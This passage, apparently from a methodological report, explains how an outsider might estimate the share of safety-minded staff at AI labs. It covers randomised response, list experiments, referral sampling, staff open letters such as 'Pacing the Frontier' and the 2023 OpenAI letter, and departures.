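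### Mode, small groups and registration

Staff should be able to answer on their own phones, away from the office network. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes an earlier study of university alumni whose grades were on file. Alumni most often falsely denied poor grades when an interviewer phoned, but false denials were also common online. A web form is therefore the better default, but it won't make everyone answer honestly.

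The organiser also has to set a minimum size for groups whose results are reported separately. Truecolorsintl, a firm that sells employee surveys, suggests hiding results for groups of fewer than five, and setting a higher minimum for sensitive topics. At a lab, 20 would be more prudent. A minimum size doesn't stop readers from subtracting one published result from another. Suppose a report shows that 126 of 150 researchers said yes, and that 123 of the 146 outside one small team did. Readers can work out that three of that team's four respondents said yes. A unanimous result also reveals every respondent's answer, however large the group.

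Background questions make respondents easier to identify. Eight teams, four offices and five bands for length of service make 160 combinations, so 400 respondents would average 2.5 per combination. Many would be the only person in their combination, and a manager with the data could name them. For most purposes, the label "research" or "other" is enough, and the signed code can include it.

Before inviting anyone, the organiser should file a public registry entry containing the exact questions, the rule for building the list, the closing date, the groups to be reported and the formulas. Otherwise someone who asks six questions can publish only the most alarming answer. *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, the registry entry for a survey of garment workers in Bangladesh, lists the kinds of misconduct the researchers asked about and the feature of the survey they varied.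 Some registries keep an entry private until the survey closes, so that it doesn't reveal the subject.

### Randomised response

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that fear distorts answers only when respondents have someone in mind who might learn their answer, think they know which answer that person wants, and expect to suffer consequences for giving a different one. At a lab, that person is often a manager, and the preferred answer may differ between labs or even between teams.

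*Randomised response* adds chance to each person's answer, which makes it harder for anyone to learn the true one. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in his 1965 paper *Randomized Response*. Each person belongs to group A or group B and privately spins a pointer that lands on "A" with probability *p* and on "B" otherwise. They then say only whether it landed on their own group. If *λ* is the share who say yes, the share who belong to A is (*λ* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1). With *p* at 0.75 and 42.5% saying yes, the share is 0.175 / 0.5, or 35%. When the true share is 50%, the method at this *p* needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest answers to a direct question.

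The forced-response version is easier to follow. Each person rolls a die in private, says yes on a one, says no on a six and answers truthfully on anything else. One sixth of all respondents therefore say yes because of the die, and two-thirds give their real answer:

*observed share* = 1/6 + (2/3) × *true share*

If 40% say yes, the true share is (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 35%. With 200 respondents, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, compared with about 7 points for a direct question.

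The protection is only partial. Someone who would stop says yes with probability 5/6, and someone who wouldn't says yes with probability 1/6, so a leaked yes has a likelihood ratio of 5. A manager who knew that 35% of staff would stop could infer a 73% chance that an employee whose yes leaked is one of them. More forced answers would protect people better, but would also widen the margin of error.

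A birthday can replace the die roll. In a doping example from DRZE's *Randomized response*, people whose mothers were born between January and April answer yes whatever the truth is, and the researchers know how common those birthdays are.

The best evidence for forced response comes from Mississippi, where voters in 2011 rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro phoned 2,655 people in 19 counties who had voted, so they could compare the answers with official results. When asked directly, 30% said they had voted no, while the actual figure was 65%. After weighting, the direct question missed the county results by an average of 24 points, and forced response by 4.

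The result is impressive, though part of it may be luck. Respondents had to say yes if their coin landed heads or if they had voted yes. Only a no voter could truthfully say no, so the coin didn't conceal the answer people were hiding. On a practice question where everyone should have said yes, about 8% said no. Similar mistakes on the real question would have inflated the estimate of no votes. When Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed for people who hadn't really flipped a coin, their estimate fell to 55%, which was still much closer to the truth than the direct answers.

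Online results are less encouraging. Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people for a survey in which they could cheat at a dice game to win $2, then asked whether they had cheated. Forced response produced no more honest answers than direct questioning. In another variant, the crosswise model, respondents say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. This method detected more cheats, but also counted some honest players as cheats.

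Randomised response can fail when respondents fear their employer. An employee whose die lands on one, and who is therefore supposed to say yes, can say no without anyone knowing. If a yes looks suspicious, cautious staff will always say no, and the false yeses meant to protect the honest ones will disappear. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) shows that in theory this makes randomised response no better than asking directly. In the paper's laboratory experiments, the method worked much better than the theory predicted, but behaviour moved towards the prediction when players could learn from data on how others had played.

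Their remedy is *hard garbling*, in which the software changes some answers. If it turns a fraction *g* of noes into yeses, the true share is (*observed share* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). With *g* at 20% and an observed 48%, the result is again 35%. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried this with employees of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*. According to VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), they surveyed 2,245 workers by phone. The share reporting physical harassment by a supervisor was 1.5% when interviewers asked directly and 5.7% with hard garbling. Spending more time building rapport had no statistically significant effect. Nobody knows the true rate, but of these tests, this one most resembles a lab's situation, because the workers were reporting on people with power over their jobs.

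If the survey software changes some noes to yeses but never the reverse, it protects only people who say yes. At a lab that prides itself on caution, the risky answer to "stop together" may be no, so the software should also change some yeses to noes. Respondents have to trust that it does this, which is easier if outsiders can inspect the code.

### List experiments

In a *list experiment*, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A random half of the sample sees only harmless statements, such as "I have changed teams this year" and "I cycle to work". The other half sees the same list plus "I would want this company to stop for six months if its main rivals had to stop too". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the extra statement. If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 2.15, the estimate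 is 35%.

A list experiment gives a very imprecise estimate. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.81/100 + 0.81/100), or about 25 points. If the estimate is 35%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 60%. A direct question to the same 200 people has a margin of about 7 points. The list experiment is less precise because only half of the people see the sensitive statement, and the harmless statements add noise to the replies. Blair and colleagues calculate that, in typical conditions, a list experiment needs 28,000 people to match a direct question put to 2,000.

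So the method makes sense only if fear distorts direct answers a lot. With these 200 people, the direct question would usually be more accurate unless fear shifted its result by more than about 12 points. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with decades of list experiments and found that the shift was typically under 10 points. It may be larger at a lab, where an employer can punish staff for their answers. Blair and colleagues did find that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments, which can also punish dissent.

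List experiments have other faults. An employee who says that every statement is true has revealed the sensitive answer, so the list should include one statement that is rarely true and one that nearly always is. Careless counting can also make people appear to agree with things that never happened. *False Positives and the “More-is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2020) cites a list experiment which estimated that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner by Singapore's prime minister. In Mississippi the method missed the county results by 15 points, which was better than asking directly but much worse than forced response. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on one of them, roughly halves the variance, which would cut the margin of error for 200 people from 25 points to 18.

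### Asking staff about their colleagues

The *network scale-up method* asks respondents how many people they know in a group, so they don't have to say whether they belong to it. *Thirty Years of The Network Scale up Method* (2020) lists uses from counting heroin users to estimating deaths in an earthquake. At a lab, the questions could be "How many colleagues have you talked to about work in the past month?" and "How many of them would want to stop if rivals had to stop too?" The estimated share is the sum of the second answers divided by the sum of the first. If 50 employees each talked to 40 colleagues, or 2,000 in total counting repeats, and report that 420 would want to stop, the estimate is 21%, or 840 people at a lab with 4,000 staff.

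People are bad at counting their acquaintances, so the organiser can instead ask how many people they know in groups of known size. If an employee knows four of the 200 people in the London office, the organiser can estimate that she knows 2% of the whole lab, or 80 people in a lab of 4,000. The estimate is more reliable when it uses several offices and excludes her own.

The 21% estimate is too low because staff don't know all their colleagues' views. Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, developed an estimator that adjusts for how visible the hidden group is to others. If colleagues recognise 60% of the people who would stop, dividing 21% by 0.6 gives the correct 35%. But getting that 60% requires asking people who would stop how many colleagues they have told, and finding a fair sample of them is as hard as the original problem. Staff who confidently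 but wrongly guess that colleagues would stop make the estimate too high.

A simpler option is to ask each respondent, "What percentage of staff here would say yes?" Someone who won't reveal her own view may still estimate her colleagues' views. These estimates also help explain behaviour, since an employee who thinks she is alone in her view is less likely to object in a meeting.

Guesses about colleagues' views can all be wrong in the same direction. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when people privately reject a view but wrongly think that most of their group accepts it. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Economists later found that most young married men in a Saudi sample privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated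 how many other men did. If worried staff at a lab kept quiet, their colleagues would underestimate how many people were worried.

People also tend to assume that others agree with them, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. In the 1970s, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed thought most others would too, and those who refused thought most would refuse. If a survey attracts many safety-minded staff, their guesses about how many colleagues share their views may therefore be too high. And if everyone read the same heated thread on the company's chat system, their guesses aren't independent, so fifty of them provide less evidence than fifty independent guesses would.

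Asking respondents for both their own view and a guess about their colleagues' views is useful, but a gap between the two can have more than one explanation. Suppose 35% of respondents say they would stop, but on average they guess that only 20% of their colleagues would. Staff may be underestimating one another, or the survey may have attracted too many people who would stop, in which case 20% could be nearer the truth. Following up with people who didn't reply can help distinguish these explanations.

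### Referral chains

When an organiser can't build a staff list, employees can recruit one another. Douglas Heckathorn introduced this method, *respondent-driven sampling*, in 1997 for populations that have no list, such as people who inject drugs. The organiser picks a few initial participants, called seeds, and gives each a small number of coupons to pass to people they know, who then get coupons of their own to pass on.

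Well-connected people are more likely to receive a coupon, so the usual estimate weights each person by 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of colleagues they know. Suppose 40 participants say yes and know 20 colleagues each, while 60 say no and know 40 each. The weights add up to 2.0 for yes and 1.5 for no, so the estimate is 57% instead of the raw 40%.

This correction doesn't help if the chain never leaves one social circle. Suppose safety-minded staff pass nine in ten coupons to each other. A chain of five referrals that starts with one of them has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never leaving the group. According to *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2016), severe bottlenecks of this kind can make adding participants improve precision more slowly than it would in an ordinary random sample.

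Participants may also choose recruits based on the survey's subject. In simulations of disease surveys, *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) found that estimates rose when infected contacts were 20% more likely than others to receive a coupon. An employee with three coupons for a survey on AI risk might well give them to the three most worried people she knows.

The organiser can reduce these problems by choosing seeds from sales, product, legal and research and giving each a few coupons. If nearly all the recruits from sales seeds work in sales, the organiser should report each department separately rather than rely on a combined figure. The coupons also create a record of who knows whom, so the organiser should delete the links as soon as the analysis is done.

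### Confidentiality and the harm from a leak

Employees usually owe their company a duty of confidentiality. Giving an opinion on a hypothetical pause shouldn't breach it, but people may use a comment box to mention an unreleased model or a failed safety test. At a publicly traded company, such as Anthropic since November 2026, that information could also affect the share price. The organiser should leave out the comment box and tell staff not to send documents. Non-disparagement agreements and whistleblower laws vary by location, so the organiser should consult a lawyer before starting the survey.

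In the EU and the UK, data protection law covers the contact list even if every name on it came from a public profile. It gives extra protection to data that reveal political or philosophical beliefs, and views on halting AI may qualify. The organiser should ask respondents only for totals when asking about colleagues, because the colleagues haven't agreed to take part. An independent ethics board should review the plan, especially if the organiser campaigns on AI.

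If the answers leaked with names attached, people could lose promotions, jobs or unvested shares. Readers might also treat one person's doubt as proof of what a whole team thinks. Staff who had seen such a leak would be unlikely to answer another survey honestly. A court can order an organiser to hand over records, so the safest policy is to collect only what the analysis needs and to delete the contact list on a date announced in advance. The invitation should describe the remaining risks and not promise that identification is impossible.

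### Which design suits which lab

The table shows margins of error in percentage points for three invented labs, assuming a fifth of staff reply and the true share is 35%. The margins cover only chance variation, not bias from the four-fifths who don't reply.

| Design | 300 staff, 60 replies | 1,000 staff, 200 replies | 5,000 staff, 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 12 | 7 | 3 |
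| Forced response | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| List experiment | 46 | 25 | 11 |

At a lab of 300, the organiser should ask directly, focus on getting more replies and publish one figure for the whole lab. In a group much smaller than 100, even a single figure could expose people, so confidential interviews are safer. With about 1,000 staff or more, forced response or hard garbling becomes practical for the one or two most sensitive questions. The organiser can ask a random half of respondents those questions directly, as a rough check on whether fear is distorting the answers.

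List experiments are a poor choice for nearly any lab. A margin of error of five points requires replies from about 5,000 people, which is almost everyone Anthropic employed in September 2026.

Network scale-up suits labs or divisions of a few hundred to perhaps 2,000 people, where staff know a fair share of their colleagues. In a bigger lab that is hiring fast, each person knows only a small share. Referral chains are worth trying at labs like Google DeepMind, where outsiders can't easily say who counts as staff, provided there are at least 1,000 or so people to recruit from. In a small lab, the chains soon run out of new people, and colleagues can guess who recruited whom.

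## Open letters and petitions signed by staff

An open letter signed by staff gives an outsider a fixed text, a list of names and usually each signer's employer. It works like a survey with one question and one possible answer. The organisers word the letter to win as many signatures as they can, signers give up their anonymity unless the organisers offer it, and nobody records who refused. The people missing from the list include some who disagreed, some who agreed but were afraid or busy, and some who never saw the letter.

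If a tenth of a lab's staff sign a letter, the result is like a survey with a 10% response rate in which every respondent said yes. Even if every signer was sincere, the share of staff who agree with the letter could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The share who are safety-minded is even harder to estimate, because people who would never delay a launch will also sign a letter if it is mild enough.

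### Five letters compared

| Letter | Request | Signatures by employer | Anonymous signers | Verification | Management's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Board to resign and reinstate Altman | OpenAI 747 of about 770 (20 November) | None known | None published | Senior executives signed; the board resisted |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | OpenAI 11, Google DeepMind 2 (current and former) | 6 of 13 | None published | OpenAI defended its safety record |
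| Letter on SB 1047, September 2024 | California's governor to sign the bill | Over 100 current and former staff of several labs | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic cautiously favoured it |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse to let the Pentagon use models for mass surveillance at home or killing without human oversight | Google 573, OpenAI 93 (28 February) | About half, at an early count | Organisers checked employment | OpenAI made its own Pentagon deal; Google negotiated |
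| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development | Anthropic 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, others 18 (28 July) | 267 of 1,134 | Unclear | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

Signature counts should be dated, because they can change within hours. The highest press figure for the 2023 letter, 747, comes from people with direct knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In February 2026, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted just over 160 signatures from Google on "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 in total, almost 400 of them from Google. The split in the table comes from a blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*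 (2026), which is a weak source, but its total of 666 falls between Engadget's figure and the nearly 900 that Fortune (2026) reported in March.

The two letters from 2024 are of little use for estimating the shares of safety-minded and commercially minded staff. "A Right to Warn" had only 13 signers, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and most of them had already left the companies they were criticising. The other letter supported SB 1047, a bill vetoed by the governor that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Signers at OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their employers, which makes each signature stronger evidence of the signer's views, but the total mixes current and former staff, so there is no clear headcount to divide it by.

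None of the five letters asked a company to stop training models. "We Will Not Be Divided" comes closest to "stop together" in form, because it asked two rivals to turn down the same work at the same time. In April 2026, Google staff went further in a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to refuse all classified military work, whatever its competitors did. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, the more than 560 signers included over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind. They were willing to give up revenue to prevent military misuse, but someone can oppose autonomous weapons and still want the next model as soon as possible.

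### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is the largest and best-documented letter on AI risk that lab staff have signed. It warns that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research.

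The copy of the list saved on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures. The table divides the number of signatures from each of three companies by different headcounts. The LinkedIn headcounts come from the AI researcher Andrew Trask, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi).

| Employer | Signatures | Denominator | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, 28 July) | 9.6% |
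| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (registration statement, 30 September) | 10.1% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 4,885 (estimate for late July) | 10.9% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 8,000 (planned for the end of 2026) | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (press reports) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Google | 191 | about 190,000 (Google's parent company) | 0.1% |

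Anthropic's rate is about 10% on any of these counts. The headcount of 4,885 assumes that Anthropic hired steadily between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If so, LinkedIn overstated its staff by about 14% in July. The same error at OpenAI would put its real headcount near 9,200 and its signing rate at 3.6%. But OpenAI is more famous, so more people may falsely or loosely claim to work there. A range of 3% to 7% is therefore a fairer summary of its signing rate.

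The Google rates are much less reliable. The signers listed Google as their employer, and they include a security executive from its cloud business, so dividing all 191 by DeepMind's staff overstates DeepMind's rate if the LinkedIn headcount is right. The 62 signers at Meta are around 0.1% of the whole company. If all 62 worked in its AI division, and that division had a hypothetical 3,000 staff, the rate there would be 2%.

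A signing rate for research staff would be more useful, but the list doesn't give one. Many signers gave no job title, and "member of technical staff" can mean almost any engineer. The list also includes recruiters, lawyers, account executives and an Anthropic consultant who wouldn't appear in a count of employees. Thezvi noticed that the biggest names signed at a far higher rate than the 4% average across the three companies, and thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. A share weighted by influence would therefore be higher than the headcount share.

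Anonymous signers made up 35% of Google's total, 24% of Anthropic's and 18% of OpenAI's. Staff may have had less to fear at the companies that endorsed the letter. Meta's 18% doesn't fit that explanation well, although it represents only 11 people. Anonymity was about twice as common on "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked managers to turn down a customer. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, the 128 anonymous signers may have been avoiding attention from strangers rather than their boss.

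#### What a signature meant

The letter didn't ask any company to slow down in July 2026. Thezvi credits its success to careful wording, such as "pacing" instead of "pause", and to its request to prepare for a decision rather than make one. People could sign it whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or would probably never be necessary.

The 70 comments that signers left show a range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Each counts as one signature, but Gao would presumably say yes to "stop together" today, and the other three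 might not. Lukewarm signers are also less likely to comment, so the comments probably make the signers as a group seem keener on a slowdown than they are.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers and said they didn't want a pause. He can speak only for those he talked to. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the AI race, complained that the letter played down the danger. A few employees who agree with him may have declined to sign for that reason, but the mild wording almost certainly gained more signers than it lost.

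Executives also signed the letter, and its website listed them first. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer, Mark Chen. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, which takes no courage and may even help a career. Employees therefore had less reason to hold back from signing, whether or not they were worried.

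OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. OpenAI said that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Altman then told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff were signing a request that OpenAI's management had already found acceptable, so their signatures don't show whether they would support a precaution that management opposed.

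The endorsements probably didn't produce most of the signatures. The list had 1,134 names on launch day and 1,224 when thezvi wrote the next day, a rise of 8%. Many people must have decided before either company commented publicly, although they may have known their bosses were in favour.

### From a signing rate to a share

Suppose a share *p* of a lab's staff is safety-minded. Let *a* be the chance that a safety-minded employee signs a letter and *b* the chance that anyone else does. The signing rate *s* then combines signatures from both groups:

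*s* = *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives a correction formula:

*p* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Take an invented lab where 20% of staff sign. An outsider thinks that between 40% and 80% of safety-minded staff would have signed, and between 2% and 10% of the rest. The share of safety-minded staff is then somewhere between 14% and 47%:

| | *b* = 2% | *b* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 40% | 47% | 33% |
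| *a* = 80% | 23% | 14% |

The number of signatures on a staff letter is a guaranteed minimum for the number of safety-minded employees only if nobody else signs, though people often assume it is one. When other employees sign too, the count can be far too high. Suppose 200 of a lab's 4,000 employees are safety-minded and half of them sign, along with 10% of the other 3,800. The letter gets 480 signatures, or 12% of staff, when only 5% of staff are safety-minded, and 380 of the signers are from the other group.

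An outsider who is unsure of *a* but confident about *b* can still calculate a minimum share by setting *a* to 100%. If 20% of staff sign and *b* is 10%, the share is at least 0.10 / 0.90, or 11%.

About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier". The wording was mild and the chief executive signed, so the signing rate among staff who are not safety-minded (*b*) could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 8%. Many safety-minded employees will have missed the letter or avoided public statements on principle, so the rate among them (*a*) might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. These guesses put the safety-minded share of staff between 4% and 62%. If *b* were 10%, the estimate would be zero whatever the value of *a*, because ordinary goodwill would explain every signature. Saying that "only a tenth of Anthropic cares about safety" amounts to assuming that *a* is 100% and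 *b* is zero, and neither is believable.

Comparisons between labs have the same weakness, because *a* (the share of safety-minded staff who sign) and *b* (the share of other staff who sign) can differ between companies. Anthropic's signing rate was between 1.3 and 3.5 times OpenAI's, but safety-minded staff may not be more common there by the same factor. Suppose 10% sign at one lab, where *a* is 40% and *b* is 5% because the chief executive has signed. At another lab 5% sign, with *a* at 20% and *b* at 1%. The safety-minded share is then 14% at the first lab and 21% at the second, even though the second has half the signing rate.

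An outsider can improve guesses about *a* and *b* by checking whether people with known views signed. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researchers who spoke publicly about the danger in September, had all signed in July. This suggests that *a* is high among outspoken people but probably lower among their quieter colleagues. To estimate *b*, the outsider could list employees who have argued publicly against any slowdown and count how many signed.

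A confidential survey can ask staff whether they signed and whether they would say yes to "stop together". The organiser can then check the survey's sample against the signature list. If 25% of respondents at Anthropic said they had signed, when only about 10% of the company did, signers would be heavily overrepresented. The organiser could correct for this by weighting signers and non-signers to match their true shares. In an invented example, 80% of the signers who replied and 30% of the non-signers who replied would stop together. The unweighted share is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30%, or 42.5%. Weighting lowers it to 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 30%, or 35%.

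### Pressure to sign in November 2023

The OpenAI staff letter has the highest signing rate of the five, at 97% (747 of 770), but it may be the least informative about employees' views on safety. Signers wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" in the way they dismissed Altman, so an employee who cared a lot about safety could have signed because the board had explained itself badly. Some people nonetheless concluded that nearly everyone at OpenAI had chosen the company's commercial success over the board's caution.

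Staff also had strong reasons to sign that had little to do with their views on AI. They were selling shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion but had not yet been paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The letter's threat that staff would leave for Microsoft carried little risk, since Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, according to VentureBeat. Few seem to have wanted to go. Wccftech relays a Business Insider report in which current and former employees called the threat a bluff and some said they had felt pressure to sign.

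Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said employees were afraid of what might happen to them if they went against him, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner has an interest in that explanation, because the alternative is that staff thought she had made a bad decision. But the employees who spoke to Business Insider were on the other side of the dispute, and they also described pressure.

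The speed of signing is consistent with a cascade, in which each new signature makes the next more likely. Around 500 people had signed when the letter came out on the Monday morning, and the total passed 700 that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day it was 747. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much such totals can depend on small differences between people. Suppose ten employees each sign once a certain number of colleagues have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person signs unprompted, which is enough for the second, and so on until all ten have signed. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the letter would stop at one signature. The signing rate would fall from 100% to 10%, even though the ten people's views had barely changed.

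When nearly all staff have signed a letter, the few missing names are conspicuous. Once 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, anyone with a staff list could identify the 23 who hadn't, and Altman might be back in charge within days. Some of the 23 may have been ill or on holiday.

The correction formula breaks down when almost everyone signs for reasons unrelated to their views on safety and commerce, because the total then barely depends on how many people are safety-minded. Suppose 95% of safety-minded staff and 98% of everyone else signed. An overall signing rate of 97% would put the safety-minded share at 33%. If the rate among safety-minded staff were 96% instead, the estimate would be 50%, and nobody can guess that rate to within one percentage point.

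#### The authors of one safety paper

The total number of signatures can hide differences between teams. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, had six core contributors. A commenter on an online forum noticed that none of them were on the early list of 505 names, and wondered whether the alignment team was unusually sympathetic to the board.

The gap shrank when other users checked a later list of 702 names. One of the paper's ten authors had left OpenAI about eight weeks earlier and couldn't have signed. Five of the other nine (56%) had signed by then, including three core contributors, compared with 91% of all staff (702 out of 770). A random draw of nine employees would have included four or more non-signers roughly 1 time in 200.

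The evidence is weaker than that calculation suggests. Co-authors talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent. This paper also drew attention because its authors stood out, and a search through enough papers would turn up an unusual group by chance. A missing signature didn't necessarily mean support for the board, either. Jan Leike, who was one of the four and led OpenAI's alignment work, had publicly called for the board to resign.

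The total also rose by another 45 after the list of 702, so about two-thirds of the remaining non-signers signed later. If the four authors missing from that list did so at the same rate, two or three of them signed, bringing the paper's rate to around 80%. Nobody appears to have repeated the check on the final list. The paper gives reason to suspect that alignment researchers signed more reluctantly than their colleagues, but it doesn't establish how many never signed.

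At least five of the nine signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, some after moving to Anthropic. The five include three of the four who hadn't signed the 2023 letter when it had 702 signatures, and two of the five who had. In this small group, signing the 2023 letter did not predict willingness to support a letter about AI risk.

### Overlapping lists

Adding the signature totals of several staff letters counts some people twice. The Decoder reported that in February 2026, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, in the same week that others signed "We Will Not Be Divided". Over 560 Google staff then signed the April letter to Pichai. Together with the February count of 573, that makes at least 1,133 signatures, but they could come from fewer than 600 people.

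Ecologists use overlap to estimate the size of animal populations, in a method called *capture–recapture*. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The fewer marked fish there are in the second batch, the larger the population must be. If *n*₁ is the size of the first batch, *n*₂ the size of the second and *m* the number in both, the estimated population is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

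The overlap between the signatories of two similar letters could give an estimate of how many employees are willing to sign such a letter. If 200 people at a hypothetical lab signed one letter, 150 signed another and 60 signed both, the estimate is 200 × 150 / 60, or 500. This would be useful because it includes people who signed neither letter.

The formula assumes that signing one letter doesn't make a person more or less likely to sign the other. This is nearly always false for staff letters, because people who enjoy public argument or have a friend among the organisers are more likely to sign both. Suppose a lab has 1,000 sympathetic employees, of whom 200 are outspoken and sign any given letter with probability 60%, while the other 800 sign with probability 5%. Each letter gets about 160 signatures, and about 74 people sign both. The formula then gives an estimate of 160 × 160 / 74,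 or about 346 sympathetic employees, roughly a third of the true number.

The same few names often appear on different letters and petitions. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees signed an open letter against the company's plan to become more commercial. Less than two weeks earlier, twelve former employees had asked a court to hear similar objections, and several people took part in both, according to Fortune. Two overlapping lists are much weaker evidence of wide support than two unrelated groups of the same size would be.

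Anonymous signatures are also a problem because nobody can match them across lists. If half the people on one list and a quarter on the other are anonymous, only about 38% of the true overlap is visible (0.5 × 0.75). An estimate based on the full totals and only the visible overlap would be about 2.7 times too high. Using only named signers on both lists avoids that error if people choose anonymity at random each time, but cautious people probably choose it every time. Pseudonyms and single names, such as "Roon" and "Shu" on the July 2026 list, also make matching harder.

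People also change jobs, so the pool of potential signers differs between the two letters. At least three of the seven named signers of "A Right to Warn" also signed "Pacing the Frontier", which had 867 named signers on launch day. The formula gives 7 × 867 / 3, or 2,023 potential signers. But if the other four no longer worked at a frontier company in July 2026, they couldn't have signed, and the calculation should use three people instead of seven. The estimate then falls to 867, the number of names already on the list.

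## Departures, hiring and the balance of views

Resigning costs an employee more than signing a letter does, because it usually means giving up a salary and some shares. A public resignation over safety is therefore good evidence of what that person thinks, but much weaker evidence of what everyone else thinks, partly because the person has just left the group whose views an outsider wants to estimate.

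The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard way of thinking about departures in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to stay and complain. OpenAI staff combined exit and voice in their letter of November 2023 by complaining and threatening to leave. Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses its most forceful critics. If the same is true of people who care about safety at AI labs, resignations gradually make a lab more commercially minded.

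Research suggests that people whose politics differ from their colleagues' don't always leave sooner. Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald followed more than 40,000 investment professionals at American private equity firms over ten years, according to Texas McCombs' *Political Misfits in the Workplace*. They used political donations to measure how far each person's views differed from those of the rest of the firm. Conservatives surrounded by liberals left sooner, but liberals surrounded by conservatives were less likely to leave than other staff. In follow-up interviews, some of the misfits said that nobody would argue their side if they left, and that they hoped to change their colleagues' minds.

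A safety-minded engineer at a commercially minded lab could follow either pattern. The study is about American party politics in private equity, which is too different from AI to use for estimating how fast people leave labs. But it is a good reason not to assume that people with minority views always leave faster.

### How to count leavers

An outsider can find departures by using public profiles to list a lab's staff, across every department, on two dates and checking which names have disappeared. News coverage is a poor substitute because reporters write about researchers who warn of catastrophe and ignore account managers who move to banks. The comparison will miss people who leave without updating their profiles, as two engineers who moved from Anthropic to Meta reportedly did, according to TechRepublic.

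Two people should then separately code each leaver's reason, using only what the person said or wrote, and compare results. Useful categories are safety, another disagreement with the company, a better job, personal reasons, dismissal and no reason given. The coders shouldn't infer a reason from the leaver's team, since a safety researcher can leave for more money, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, had worked on how to train models.

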